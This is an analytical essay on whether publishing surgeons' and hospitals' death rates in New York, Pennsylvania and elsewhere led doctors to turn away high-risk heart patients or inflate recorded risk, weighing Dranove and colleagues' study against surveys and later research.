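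Sicker patients' risk rose by about a sixth, not by the quarter that Dranove and colleagues' figures imply. The researchers describe the rise as about 2.3 points on a base of 9.4%. But the 2.3 is r alone, which measures how much worse sicker patients fared than healthier ones. The increase for sicker patients themselves was about 2.1 points. The 9.4% is the rate for all heart attack patients, and the rate for sicker ones must have been nearer 13%.

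The evidence that deaths rose is weak. The estimated increase of 0.45 percentage points, on a base of 33%, would mean about 145 extra deaths a year, but its standard error is 0.32, so the data are compatible with anything from a small fall to an increase of about one point. Among sicker patients, the increase is statistically significant only with the later of the two start dates.

Because health got worse and spending went up, Dranove and colleagues didn't need to put a dollar value on health to conclude that social welfare had fallen.

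### What the bypass patients alone would have shown

Earlier studies of New York's programme looked only at patients who had surgery and reported large improvements. Dranove and colleagues applied the same approach to their 967,882 bypass patients. In New York and Pennsylvania, the share who died within a year of surgery fell by 1.17 percentage points (0.28) or 1.02 points (0.38) relative to other states, at a time when about 11% of such patients died within a year. An earlier study had found that deaths within 30 days fell by 0.7 points in New York. Someone who looked only at these patients' records would have concluded that publication was saving lives.

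Deaths among heart attack patients rose by an estimated 0.45 points over the same years. Dranove and colleagues conclude that deaths after surgery fell because surgeons were operating on healthier people, not because care had improved.

Their data don't fully establish that selection caused the fall in deaths. The illness they could measure explains very little of it. When they allowed for whether a bypass patient had been in hospital the year before, the death rate still fell by 1.02 percentage points among healthier patients and by 1.26 points among sicker ones. A previous stay raises a bypass patient's risk of death by only 2.7 points. Even if every bypass patient had had one before publication, and surgeons had then cut this share by 5%, the death rate would have fallen by just 0.14 points. If selection caused the rest of the fall, it must have worked through things surgeons can see that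 aren't recorded in Medicare claims. That is quite possible, and the theory predicts it, but safer surgery would produce the same numbers.

The results for heart attack patients don't show whether surgery became safer either. If safer surgery had cut the death rate in the year after a bypass by one percentage point, the death rate among all heart attack patients would have fallen by at most about 0.16 points, because no more than 16% of them had the operation. The uncertainty around the estimate of +0.45 points is just wide enough to include a fall of that size.

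### Can the lost procedures explain the harm?

The rise in heart failure among sicker patients looks too big to be explained by the change in their treatment. Of every 1,000 sicker patients, 15 to 17 fewer had an angioplasty, and the number who had a bypass changed by 1 or 2. About 21 more returned with heart failure and 4 more with another heart attack. Even if every patient who missed a procedure had returned with heart failure because of it, that would not account for all the extra cases.

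The figures are more consistent when Dranove and colleagues compare the two states only with their neighbours New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland. Sicker patients then have about 30 fewer procedures per 1,000 patients, and 15 more per 1,000 return with heart failure. But for the missed procedures to explain that increase, each would still have to raise a patient's risk by about 50 percentage points, when the normal risk is around 13%.

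Dranove and colleagues call the effect "large but plausible". They say it is roughly proportional to the total drop in the intensive treatments they observed, and that other, unobserved changes in care probably accompanied that drop. Hospitals had responded to the report cards by changing their marketing, management and patient care, and may have become more cautious about every invasive procedure on a sick patient. The delays could also have done harm. Among sicker patients, about 23 fewer per 1,000 had a catheterisation within a day.

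Surgeons could also have changed which of the sicker patients they operated on without changing how many. Among sicker heart attack patients who got a bypass, previous hospital spending rose by 5.8% in the two states between 1990 and 1994, compared with 13.9% in other states and 10.4% in the neighbouring ones. This suggests that surgeons were passing over the sickest patients, so more patients may have lost an operation than the totals show.

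These answers are reasonable, but they leave most of the harm to changes that nobody measured.

Another possible explanation is that part of the estimated effect existed before publication. The equation has a separate constant for each state and each year to capture the overall level of readmissions, but it uses a single number, q, for the normal gap between sicker and healthier patients. q is estimated mostly from patients in other states. The estimate r is the gap in New York and Pennsylvania after publication, minus q. If sicker patients in those two states had always fared unusually badly compared with healthier ones, r would be positive even if publication had changed nothing.

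The paper's tables show signs of this. With the whole country as the comparison, the normal gap in heart failure is 4.89 points and r is 2.27, so the gap in the two states after publication is 7.16 points. With only the neighbouring states as the comparison, the normal gap is 5.52 points and r is 1.57, so the gap after publication is 7.09 points, almost the same. The estimated effect shrinks because the normal gap is wider in that part of the country. Similarly, for spending, the normal gap rises from 7.3% to 10.8%, and r goes from +3.4% to −0.6%.

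Knowing the gap in New York and Pennsylvania before publication would settle this, but the paper doesn't give it. The estimated rise of about 2 points among sicker patients could therefore be too high by an unknown amount. The estimated average rise of half a point doesn't have this problem, because the first equation compares each state with its own past.

### How firm the average effects are

Dranove and colleagues tested their results in two main ways. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with neighbouring states, which resemble them more than a state like Arizona does. They also compared them with the whole country, but gave the two publishing states their own straight-line trend from 1987 onwards in case they had been drifting away from the others before publication. All the estimates here use the earlier New York date.

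| Effect on all heart attack patients | Against all other states | Against three neighbours | With a separate trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | +0.60 (0.21) | +0.42 (0.36) | +0.27 (0.10) |
| Angioplasty | −1.69 (1.22) | −0.93 (0.96) | +0.10 (0.65) |
| Hospital spending (%) | +3.9 (1.1) | +1.7 (1.2) | +3.5 (2.8) |
| Return with heart failure | +0.50 (0.10) | +0.41 (0.09) | +0.01 (0.10) |
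| Return with another heart attack | +0.02 (0.08) | +0.17 (0.09) | −0.23 (0.07) |
| Death | +0.45 (0.32) | +0.44 (0.16) | +0.10 (0.30) |

The rise in heart failure remains when New York and Pennsylvania are compared with neighbouring states. In that comparison, the rise in spending is less than half as large and no longer statistically significant, so the claim that publishing death rates raised spending is weaker than the claim that it harmed patients.

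The separate trend weakens the findings more. When it is included, the average rise in heart failure disappears and repeat heart attacks fall. Dranove and colleagues say that the trend does not account for the differences in complications between the publishing states and other areas. That is true of the gap between sicker and healthier patients, where r stays at 2.27, but the trend is the same for both groups and so could hardly have changed that gap. Testing whether sicker patients were already falling behind would require a separate trend for them.

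This doesn't show that the average harm was zero. Publication covers only the last years of the data, so a trend line that rises from 1987 is strongly correlated with it. If the harm built up gradually as more doctors learned of the ratings, the trend line would account for part of it. The data contain too few years to separate a slow effect of publication from a trend that was already under way.

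There are also only two publishing states. The data cover more than a million and a half patients, but if something else happened to heart care in New York in 1991, it affected all of New York's patients together. *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes* shows formally that with only a few policy changes, adding more comparison states never averages away the peculiarities of the places that changed, and the usual ways of calculating uncertainty aren't appropriate. According to *Pitfalls when estimating treatment effects using clustered data*, standard errors that allow for patients being grouped in states can fail when few of the groups received the treatment. New York and Pennsylvania also share a border, which makes the problem worse. Alvarez and Ferman (2020), in *Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Units and Spatial Correlation*,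 show that some methods designed for this situation work with a single treated place but may fail with two or more if nearby places share shocks.

The standard errors changed a good deal between versions of the study. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2002), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, warned that most studies of this kind had biased standard errors because they ignored how a state's results in one year resemble its results in the next. Dranove and colleagues' working paper, circulated in January 2002, allowed for similarities among patients in the same state and year, but not from one year to the next. The 2003 paper allows for both. Nearly all the estimates are the same, but the standard error on the fall in angioplasty among all patients doubled, from 0.61 to 1.22, and the fall was no longer significant. The standard error on the improvement in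 heart failure among healthier patients halved, from 0.16 to 0.08. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* (2002), a summary of the working paper, reported no measurable benefit for healthier patients, while the published paper reports a small one from the same estimate.

A rough idea of how much heart failure rates move for other reasons comes from California and Wisconsin. Both had report cards based on routine discharge summaries, which rated hospitals by illness and which Dranove and colleagues thought unlikely to affect treatment much in this period. They found no robust change in who had surgery there. Yet heart failure among heart attack patients in those states fell by 0.6 points relative to states without report cards. If those report cards did nothing, then heart failure rates in a pair of states can drift by more than the half-point that Dranove and colleagues attribute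 to publication in New York and Pennsylvania. (If they did improve care, that would be a point in favour of rating hospitals by illness.)

The measure of illness, hospital spending in the previous year, is crude too. About 71% of heart attack patients had no such spending, so an active 66-year-old and a frail 85-year-old who had both stayed out of hospital count as equally healthy. For bypass patients, the measure may also include an earlier stay for the same heart trouble, so a change in where or when doctors did the preliminary tests could look like a change in illness. The shift towards healthier patients doesn't depend on that problem, though, because it also appears in spending before a heart attack. Among heart attack patients who went on to have a bypass, spending in the year before the heart attack fell by 8.8% in New York and Pennsylvania, while it rose by 3.1% in other states and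 fell by 2.7% in the neighbouring ones.

That shift is the best-supported result in the study. It appears with either start date, whether measured in dollars or days, and whether the two states are compared with distant or neighbouring ones. Comparisons with other states also give good support for the average harm to heart attack patients, but this result assumes that the two states weren't already diverging from the others.

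### Who was choosing whom

Chen (2009), in *Why Are Health Care Report Cards So Bad (Good)?*, calls the study "arguably the most authoritative verdict" on report cards but objects to inferring from a healthier group of bypass patients that surgeons were turning people away. In Chen's model, surgeons select patients before the first ratings come out, to improve their scores, and patients select surgeons afterwards. Patients' choices alone could make the average bypass patient look healthier. A single estimate for the whole period after publication mixes both kinds of selection, so Chen proposes a separate estimate for each period.

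In the model, weak surgeons also can't easily hide their lack of skill by refusing sick patients, because report cards give the number of operations as well as the death rate, and a surgeon who refuses patients performs fewer operations. If both surgeons draw on the same mix of patients, the weaker one can't imitate the better one, and neither refuses anybody. But if a referring doctor sends the sicker patients to the better surgeon, he may have to refuse some of them to prove how good he is.

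Chen's objection is weaker against the statewide figures than against figures for single hospitals. If the same people had surgery and only chose different surgeons, the average illness of all bypass patients in the two states would stay the same, but it fell by 7%. To explain that fall, patients' choices would have to change who had surgery in those states, for example by sending the sickest across the state border. But the figures for heart attack patients go by where the patient lives, so a New Yorker who had a bypass in Ohio still counts in New York's figures.

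Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality*, tried to separate surgeons' choice of patients from patients' choice of surgeons. In the early 1990s, Pennsylvania's surgeons already had a reason to improve their figures, but patients had no ratings to read. According to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), bypass deaths fell by only 0.05 points in this period, and Chen and Meinecke found no selection by surgeons. This doesn't contradict Dranove and colleagues, who date any effect in Pennsylvania from 1993. Surgeons may have begun to care about their figures only when the public could see them.

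Evidence from inside New York is harder to explain by selection. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, followed the state's hospitals from 1991 to 1999. In the 12 months after the state first identified a hospital as having a significantly high death rate, that hospital did about 4.9 fewer bypass operations a month (2.4), when the average hospital did about 50. Nearly all of the decline was in low-risk patients. The number of high-risk patients did not fall, although a hospital with a bad rating has an obvious reason to avoid them.

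That looks more like patients and their doctors avoiding a badly rated hospital than like the hospital avoiding sick patients. But surgeons throughout New York may also have become more cautious about taking sick patients when publication began, and a comparison between New York hospitals wouldn't show a change they all shared. Cutler and colleagues also had no data from outside the state and no records of patients who never had surgery, so they couldn't tell whether the missing patients had gone to another hospital or not had an operation at all.

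Dranove and his colleagues caution that they had at most four years of data after publication in New York and two in Pennsylvania, too few to show slower benefits that could eventually outweigh the early harm. The study also covers only patients aged 65 and over, although younger heart attack patients were more likely to have a bypass. They don't conclude that report cards are harmful in general. Sicker heart attack patients did end up in teaching hospitals more often, and they take this as a sign that publication could do good if the ratings gave surgeons less to gain from refusing patients.

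## Do doctors turn high-risk patients away when deaths are published?

In the 1990s, most of the heart surgeons who answered surveys in New York and Pennsylvania said they had refused a high-risk bypass patient or become less willing to operate on one. Hospital records fit these answers fairly well for angioplasty but much less well for bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues had to infer refusals from a change in how ill bypass patients were on average, so more direct evidence about doctors' decisions is important.

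### What doctors say

Schneider and Epstein (1996), in *Influence of cardiac-surgery performance reports on referral practices and access to care*, surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons in 1995, about three years after the state's guide to bypass surgery first came out. Among the surgeons, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients who needed a bypass. Among the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. Their answers are a useful check on the surgeons' because cardiologists had no bypass ratings to protect.

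The surgeons may have overestimated the threat to their referrals. In the same survey, 87% of cardiologists said the guide had little or no influence on where they sent patients. *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (Brown, Epstein and Schneider, 2013) reports a similar result from a 2011 survey of New York cardiologists, after 20 years of published surgeon ratings. Only a quarter said the ratings had a moderate or substantial effect on their referrals.

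For *Public reporting of surgical mortality* (1999), Burack, Impellizzeri and colleagues sent an anonymous questionnaire to all 150 heart surgeons in New York in 1997, and 104 replied. Of those 104, 62% said they had refused to operate on at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, mainly because death rates were published. Even if none of the other 46 surgeons had refused anyone, that would be 43% of the state's heart surgeons. However, 70% of those who replied said their practice had not changed. If everyone answered both questions, at least 32% gave both answers, perhaps because they didn't consider one refusal in a year a change.

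The questionnaire also compared high-risk bypass patients with patients who had an ascending aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. New York didn't publish death rates for dissection surgery. The surgeons treated a significantly larger share of the bypass patients without an operation, as one would expect if publication made them cautious. But a patient with a dissection will usually die without surgery, while a bypass candidate may be able to have drugs or an angioplasty instead. Even if both had the same chance of dying in surgery, some of the difference would probably exist without published death rates.

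The original paper's abstract gives 62% as the share of surgeons who had refused a patient, but a later review by heart surgeons, *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017), gives 67%. Another later account, by Leivaditis and colleagues, reports that 66% of the surgeons were less likely to operate on the bypass patient than on an equally risky dissection patient. The abstract gives no percentage for that comparison.

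Doctors who perform angioplasty give similar answers. Craig Narins and colleagues surveyed those named in New York's reports for 1998 to 2000, and almost 80% of respondents said publication had influenced their decisions about high-risk patients (Robeznieks, 2005). For *A Survey of Interventional Cardiologists' Attitudes and Beliefs About Public Reporting*, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018) contacted 456 angioplasty doctors in New York and Massachusetts, and 149 replied. Of these, 65% said they had avoided an angioplasty at least twice because a bad outcome might hurt their published results, and 59% said colleagues had sometimes or often pressed them to avoid one because the patient might die. More experienced doctors were less likely to report avoiding patients.

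Two-thirds of the doctors didn't reply, and those who feel strongly about ratings may have been the most eager to answer. Even if none of those who didn't reply had avoided a procedure, the share among all 456 would be 21%. A research grant from Abiomed paid for the survey, according to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *How do public 'report cards' affect physicians' treatment decisions?* (2018). Abiomed makes a pump that supports failing hearts, so it could gain if doctors treated more very sick patients.

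Surveys are the only evidence here of doctors' motives. A hospital record can show that a patient had no operation, but not that the surgeon was worried about a rating. But doctors have reasons to misreport their behaviour. Those who dislike ratings may exaggerate the harm, and 85% of Narins's respondents disagreed that death rates accurately measure a doctor's quality. Others may be ashamed to admit that they put a rating ahead of a patient. In the 2018 survey, 95% believed that other cardiologists in their state sometimes or often avoided procedures because of publication, while 65% admitted doing so twice themselves.

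None of these surveys followed the refused patients, so they can't show whether another doctor treated them or how they fared.

### Angioplasty after a heart attack

Records of heart attack patients include people who never had a procedure, so researchers can use them to check whether doctors treat fewer patients where deaths are published. *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) used Medicare data on about 98,000 heart attack patients from 2002 to 2010 to compare New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which published angioplasty deaths, with seven nearby states that did not. In 2010, 37.7% of patients in the publishing states had an angioplasty, compared with 42.7% in the other states. After adjusting for differences between patients, the odds of having one were 18% lower in the publishing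 states.

Joynt and colleagues describe the gaps as greatest among the sickest patients, but this depends on how the gaps are measured. In the type of heart attack that usually means a completely blocked artery, the rates were 61.8% in the reporting states and 68.0% in the others. Among patients with cardiac arrest or cardiogenic shock, in which the heart is too weak to supply the body, they were 41.5% and 46.7%. These gaps of 6.2 and 5.2 points are slightly larger than the 5.0 points for all patients, but slightly smaller as a proportion of the other states' rates (9% and 11%, compared with 12% for all patients). The adjusted odds ratios do indicate larger gaps for both groups, at 0.73 and 0.79 compared with 0.82 for all patients, but the margins of error overlap heavily.

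The comparison over time is more informative, because Massachusetts began publishing during the study.

| Angioplasty rate (%) | Massachusetts before | Massachusetts after | Other states before | Other states after | Difference-in-differences (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heart attack patients | 40.6 | 41.1 | 41.8 | 45.6 | −3.3 |
| Shock or cardiac arrest | 44.2 | 43.9 | 36.6 | 44.8 | −8.5 |

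The sickest patients do stand out here. Massachusetts doctors kept treating them at almost the same rate, while the rate in the other states rose by 8.2 points. Publication may have prevented a similar rise in Massachusetts, or the other states may simply have caught up with Massachusetts, which had been ahead. Both differences are statistically significant, but they rest on a single state's change of policy.

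Evidence from individual hospitals makes the first explanation more likely. Shahian and colleagues describe a study by McCabe and colleagues of four large Massachusetts hospitals that the state had identified as having high angioplasty death rates. After the state identified them, the predicted risk of their patients fell by 18% relative to other hospitals in the state. The drop was clearest in less urgent cases, where doctors have more freedom to turn patients away.

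It is harder to establish whether patients died because they did not get these procedures. Joynt and colleagues found no difference in overall deaths between the two groups of states, but their study could easily have missed a moderate effect. If 12% of heart attack patients die, the difference in death rates between two groups of this size has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. With five fewer angioplasties per 100 patients, as in 2010, each missed procedure would have to raise the patient's risk of death by about 8 percentage points for the difference to be twice its standard error.

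Waldo and colleagues (2015) did find more deaths. They compared New York and Massachusetts with six neighbouring states between 2005 and 2011, using a sample of hospital stays that wasn't limited to Medicare patients. Shahian and colleagues give the results as adjusted odds ratios:

| Outcome in the publishing states | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Having an angioplasty | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.96 |
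| Death in hospital, all heart attack patients | 1.21 | 1.06 to 1.37 |
| Death in hospital, patients who had an angioplasty | 0.71 | 0.62 to 0.83 |
| Death in hospital, patients who didn't | 1.30 | 1.13 to 1.50 |

As in the invented example of the 100 diabetics, results were better among treated patients while more patients died overall.

Shahian and colleagues call the study "a compelling demonstration of the negative effect of risk aversion". I think that is too strong. The study has no data from before publication began, so the two states may always have differed from their neighbours. It also counts only deaths in hospital, and hospitals that keep patients longer will record more of them. In the same database and years, patients with cardiogenic shock stayed a median of 12 days in New York and Massachusetts and 9 days in neighbouring states (Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues, 2019, *Association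 between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support*). If heart attack patients in general also stayed longer, that could explain some of the extra deaths.

Singh and colleagues studied mechanical support, meaning pumps and similar devices that take over part of the heart's work. After they matched patients on illness and other characteristics, 32.2% of shock patients in the publishing states had such support, against 36.4% elsewhere. Their main result is an odds ratio of 0.50, which is hard to reconcile with those percentages, since they give a ratio of about 0.83. They counted the heart-lung machine that surgeons use in many bypass operations as mechanical support. In the publishing states, 10.1% of the matched patients had a bypass, compared with 18.5% elsewhere, so part of the gap in support may be a gap in surgery. Fewer operations on patients in shock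 would still fit with surgeons refusing them. Deaths in hospital were higher in the publishing states overall, but not among the shock patients who had had a heart attack.

Differing definitions of shock make other comparisons of shock patients less reliable too. A study by Moscucci and colleagues found that these patients made up 2.56% of angioplasty patients in a Michigan registry but only 0.38% in New York. New York defined shock much more strictly, so the true difference was probably smaller. New York has since removed shock patients from its angioplasty ratings.

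Some evidence on angioplasty also goes against the idea that doctors turn high-risk patients away. Cavender and colleagues examined 1.34 million procedures from 2009 to 2011 and found that patients' average predicted risk of death was 1.37% in three states that published deaths and 1.39% in the rest of the country. Shahian and colleagues point out that a registry of procedures leaves out patients who never had one. Still, if doctors were refusing many of the riskiest patients, the patients they did treat would probably have a lower average predicted risk than patients elsewhere.

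### Bypass patients

The best-known evidence that surgeons in New York refused bypass patients is a study by Omoigui and colleagues (1996) of New Yorkers who had bypass surgery at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. The clinic operated on about 61 of them a year from 1980 to 1988 and 96 a year from 1989 to 1993, although referrals from other states were falling. The New Yorkers were also sicker than patients from elsewhere.

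Mark Chassin, who had helped to create New York's programme, and his colleagues replied that publication began only in December 1990, so two of the five "after" years came before any effect was likely. The 482 patients who went to Cleveland were also only 0.65% of the 74,359 New Yorkers who had a bypass in those five years, and the increase was about 35 patients a year. Patrick Romano, who studied California's ratings, drew a similar conclusion from the evidence on patients leaving New York, and told HealthLeaders Media that it was "not a serious problem".

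Chassin and colleagues added that surgeons in New York were taking on more high-risk patients. The number of bypass patients with a predicted risk of death above 7.5% rose by 73%, from 804 in 1990 to 1,391 in 1992, while the number of low-risk patients rose by 11%. If the predictions are right, this is strong evidence that surgeons were not refusing high-risk patients in large numbers. But the predictions depend on the illnesses that hospitals record, so the number of high-risk patients would also rise if hospitals recorded more illnesses for equally sick patients.

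Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) avoided that problem in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* by using Medicare data, which also cover New Yorkers who had surgery in other states. Between 12.5% and 14.3% of older New York bypass patients left the state for surgery in 1987 to 1989, compared with 11.3% in 1992. Over the same years, the number of bypass operations on older New Yorkers rose by 57%, and the share of patients over 80 rose from 7% to 11%. Among New Yorkers aged 65 to 70 who had a heart attack, the share who had a bypass rose from 3.4% to 8.4%.

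This makes a general loss of access very unlikely. A smaller effect is still possible, because bypass surgery was expanding nationally and New York's rates stayed below the national rates. The data also stop in 1992, the year New York began regularly publishing surgeons' death rates. With two more years of data, Dranove and colleagues also found that the number of operations didn't fall, though the mix of patients who had them changed.

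Later studies of bypass surgery mostly found that the average risk of patients held steady or rose:

- In California, which began mandatory publication in 2003, average predicted risk was 3.06% that year and 3.05% in 2006.
- In north-west England, it rose from 3.0% in 1997–1998 to 3.5% in 2004–2005, and the share of high-risk patients grew from 15.4% to 18.2% after publication began.
- In Massachusetts, it was above the national average from 2003 to 2007 and about the same from 2008 to 2014, according to Shahian, Torchiana and colleagues (2019), in *Mandatory public reporting of cardiac surgery outcomes*.

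The Massachusetts average hides a fall in the share of the most desperate cases. In the data that the state's hospitals sent to the national registry, the proportion of bypass patients in cardiogenic shock fell from 2.1% in 2003 to 0.8% in 2014, while in the rest of the country it went from 1.9% to 2.0%. Surgeons may have started avoiding such patients. But Massachusetts had panels of surgeons and data managers check every claim of shock against the patient's chart, so hospitals may have become more careful about claiming it. The researchers call the evidence for avoidance "conflicting and inconclusive", which seems fair.

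Chen and Meinecke found only a tiny fall in bypass deaths in Pennsylvania before patients could read the ratings, which also counts against selection. Safer surgery and healthier patients would each lower the death rate, so neither effect could have cancelled out the other. But this evidence covers only the period before surgeons' results were public.

*Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) extends the evidence beyond heart surgery. It covers 111,431 people diagnosed with bowel cancer in England between April 2011 and March 2015, a period during which the country began publishing named surgeons' results. The study counts everyone diagnosed, whether or not they had an operation, so it includes patients whom surgeons turned down. The share who had major surgery was 63.3% before publication and 63.2% afterwards, and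 the predicted risk of those who had planned operations didn't change either.

I find this the most convincing of the negative results, although the study had no comparison group. Data quality may also have changed over time, according to a summary from LSHTM, where some of the research took place. The result may not apply to American heart surgery. Major surgery is the main hope of a cure for most bowel cancers, so refusing it is harder to justify than refusing heart surgery to a patient who could have an angioplasty. A surgeon in a national health service probably also loses less income from a poor rating.

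### Can the surveys and the records both be right?

A few refusals per surgeon would hardly show in these averages. Suppose a surgeon would normally operate on 150 patients a year with an average predicted risk of 2.5%, but refuses one whose risk is 15%. The average for the remaining 149 falls to 2.42%. In north-west England, average risk rose by half a percentage point over seven years for other reasons, a change about six times as large as that drop.

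The New York survey implies at least 64 refusals in a year, unless several surgeons refused the same patient. The true number was probably higher, because many respondents had refused more than one patient. But the state had about 15,000 bypass operations a year in the early 1990s, so even several hundred refusals could go unnoticed in the records among the other changes in heart surgery. The surveys and the records are therefore compatible. The records are good evidence that surgeons didn't abandon high-risk patients as a group, but much weaker evidence that they operated on every patient who would have benefited.

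As in the diabetes example, surgeons can protect a rating by avoiding only the patients whose risk the model underestimates. Shahian (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2*, explains that a model can work well overall and still underestimate the risk of a few patients with rare and very dangerous conditions that it leaves out. A handful of these patients could change a surgeon's adjusted rate. If surgeons refuse only them, the average predicted risk of the patients they do operate on may not fall, because the model doesn't account for how sick the refused patients were.

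### Race as a sign of risk

Doctors may also use a patient's race as a rough guide to risk. If they believe minority patients are more likely to die because of factors the model misses, publishing death rates gives them a reason to avoid those patients. *Racial profiling* (Werner, Asch and Polsky, 2005) tested this by comparing the use of heart procedures in New York and in other states, before and after New York's first bypass ratings.

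White patients were already more likely to have a bypass than Black or Hispanic patients. After publication, the gap between white and Black patients grew by 2.0 percentage points more in New York than elsewhere (95% interval 0.7 to 3.4), and the gap between white and Hispanic patients by 3.4 points more (0.8 to 5.9). The gaps for angioplasty and catheterisation, which New York wasn't yet rating, did not grow in this way, so it is less likely that minority patients' access to heart care was getting worse in general. The bypass gap later returned to about its old level, so the effect may have been temporary.

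Mukamel and colleagues found that publishing ratings helped minority patients in the same state reach better surgeons, according to the Commonwealth Fund's summary of their work, *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities*. This is compatible with Werner's finding, because Mukamel's study concerns patients who had surgery, while Werner's concerns who got it.

### When is a refusal harmful?

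A patient refused by one surgeon may find a better one. In the New York survey, surgeons with less than ten years' experience or fewer than 100 cases a year were more likely to refuse patients, and they may have been right to do so. After California published death rates, the average predicted risk of patients at hospitals with high death rates fell by about 25%, while the statewide average stayed the same, so the sicker patients had presumably gone to other hospitals.

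The gain from this kind of sorting may be modest. Glance and colleagues found that in New York, from 1997 to 1999, a 10-point increase in a patient's predicted risk went with a surgeon whose ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.034 lower. For a patient with a 12% risk, that difference lowers the chance of dying by about 0.4 percentage points. A patient who misses out on a useful operation could easily lose far more than that.

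Some patients are better off if nobody operates. Shahian and colleagues suggest that publication may spare some families "the ordeal of a hopeless intervention". A common hard case is a patient who remains unconscious after doctors restart their heart. Angioplasty may repair the artery, but doctors must decide whether to perform it before they know if the brain will recover.

An operation with a high risk of death can still be worth doing. In 1913, Codman argued that surgeons should be willing to remove a cancerous stomach even if half of their patients died, because patients were almost certain to die of the disease without the operation. The decision to operate should depend on the treatment effect, which is the patient's expected outcome with the operation minus the expected outcome without it. A surgeon's score doesn't account for what would happen without the operation, so any futile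 operations that publication prevents are prevented partly by luck.

The 2018 survey gives some reason to think that many of the avoided angioplasties weren't futile. It asked about medically indicated procedures, so the doctors were reporting that they had avoided treatment they themselves thought appropriate. *Public reporting of percutaneous coronary interventions*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, adds that the gap in rates between publishing states and others is largest for patients with shock, who may benefit most, though the Medicare figures show that the size of the gap depends on the measure. But Joynt and colleagues found no difference in overall deaths, which is what one would expect if most of the missing procedures had been futile.

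*Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate* (Waterworth, Soon and colleagues, 2008) is unusual because it followed patients whom surgeons turned down. Of 382 people referred to six surgeons at a Manchester hospital in 2002 and 2003, 49 didn't have an operation. In 33 of those cases, the surgeon thought the risk too high. Two years later, 57.6% of these 33 patients were still alive, compared with 94.5% of the patients who had surgery.

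That gap doesn't measure the benefit of surgery, because the refused patients were sicker to begin with. About a third of all 49 had lung disease, compared with 12% of those who had an operation. But the typical predicted risk for the 49 was only about 5%, compared with 4% for the patients the surgeons accepted. Suppose the surgeons could see dangers that the score missed, and the 33 really had a 20% risk of dying in surgery. The operation would still have improved their two-year survival if fewer than 28% of those who survived it died in the rest of the two years.

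Nobody knows whether they would have done that well. Waterworth and colleagues had also hoped to compare these refusals with those made before surgeons expected their death rates to be published, but the hospital had no computerised records for that period.

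## Do hospitals change the record instead of the care?

A hospital can lower its risk-adjusted death rate without treating anyone differently. It can record more illness in its patients, which raises the predicted number of deaths, or it can keep a death or an operation out of the count. In New York, higher recorded risk accounted for about half of the fall in the risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery between 1989 and 1992. Some of that extra risk was probably real, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

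### How recording an illness lowers the rate

The adjusted rate divides actual deaths by expected deaths, so anything that raises expected deaths lowers the rate. Normand and Shahian report that in the model Massachusetts used for its 2002 bypass patients, kidney failure multiplied the odds of death by 2.39. About 7% of those patients had it on their record.

Suppose a hospital operates on 500 patients and 11 die. For simplicity, this example gives every patient without kidney failure a 2% risk of death. The Massachusetts weight then raises the risk to 4.65% for a patient with kidney failure.

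| Patients recorded with kidney failure | Expected deaths | Ratio | Adjusted rate (state rate 2.19%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 465 × 2% + 35 × 4.65% = 10.9 | 1.01 | 2.20% |
| 70 | 430 × 2% + 70 × 4.65% = 11.9 | 0.93 | 2.03% |

Doubling the recorded cases lowers the rate by about 8%, and the same 11 people die.

Urgency has a larger effect and is also more subjective. In Massachusetts, 34% of the operations were elective and 62% were urgent, and an urgent operation had 2.55 times the odds of death of an elective one. If the hospital relabelled half of its elective patients as urgent, its ratio would fall by a little over a tenth.

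An extra entry also improves the score more when the patient is already very sick, because the weights multiply the odds of death. Recording kidney failure raises a patient's expected risk by 2.65 percentage points if it starts at 2%, but by 17 points if it starts at 20%. Five false entries for patients at 20% would add almost as many expected deaths as the 35 extra entries in the table.

A simulation based on the records of all 16 Dutch heart surgery centres showed the same pattern. To look average, an underperforming centre had to record four risk factors 1.8 times as often if the extra entries went to random patients, but only 1.1 times as often if they went to the patients with the highest risk scores. In the second case, the share of patients recorded as having a badly weakened heart, for example, rose only from 8.4% to 9.3%. Chance alone gives that share a standard deviation of about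 0.9 points in a centre with 1,000 operations a year, so the change would be hard to spot.

### Did New York's patients really become sicker?

Green and Wintfeld objected in *Report cards on cardiac surgeons* (1995) that New York's ratings could improve without better care. Hospitals were recording more risk factors than when the programme began, and that alone would make adjusted death rates fall.

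The state's totals suggest how much this could explain. Among 57,187 bypass patients from 1989 to 1992, the actual death rate fell from 3.52% to 2.78%, a drop of 21%, while the adjusted rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45%, a drop of 41%. These figures imply that the expected death rate rose by 34%. If recorded risk had stayed at its 1989 level, the adjusted rate would have fallen by only 21%.

Patients were getting older, and hospitals can't easily fake age. But the share of elderly bypass patients who were over 80 rose by only about four percentage points between the late 1980s and 1992. If the additional patients over 80 were ten years older than the ones they replaced, the Massachusetts weight for age implies that average risk rose by 2% or 3%, so most of the 34% must have come from something else.

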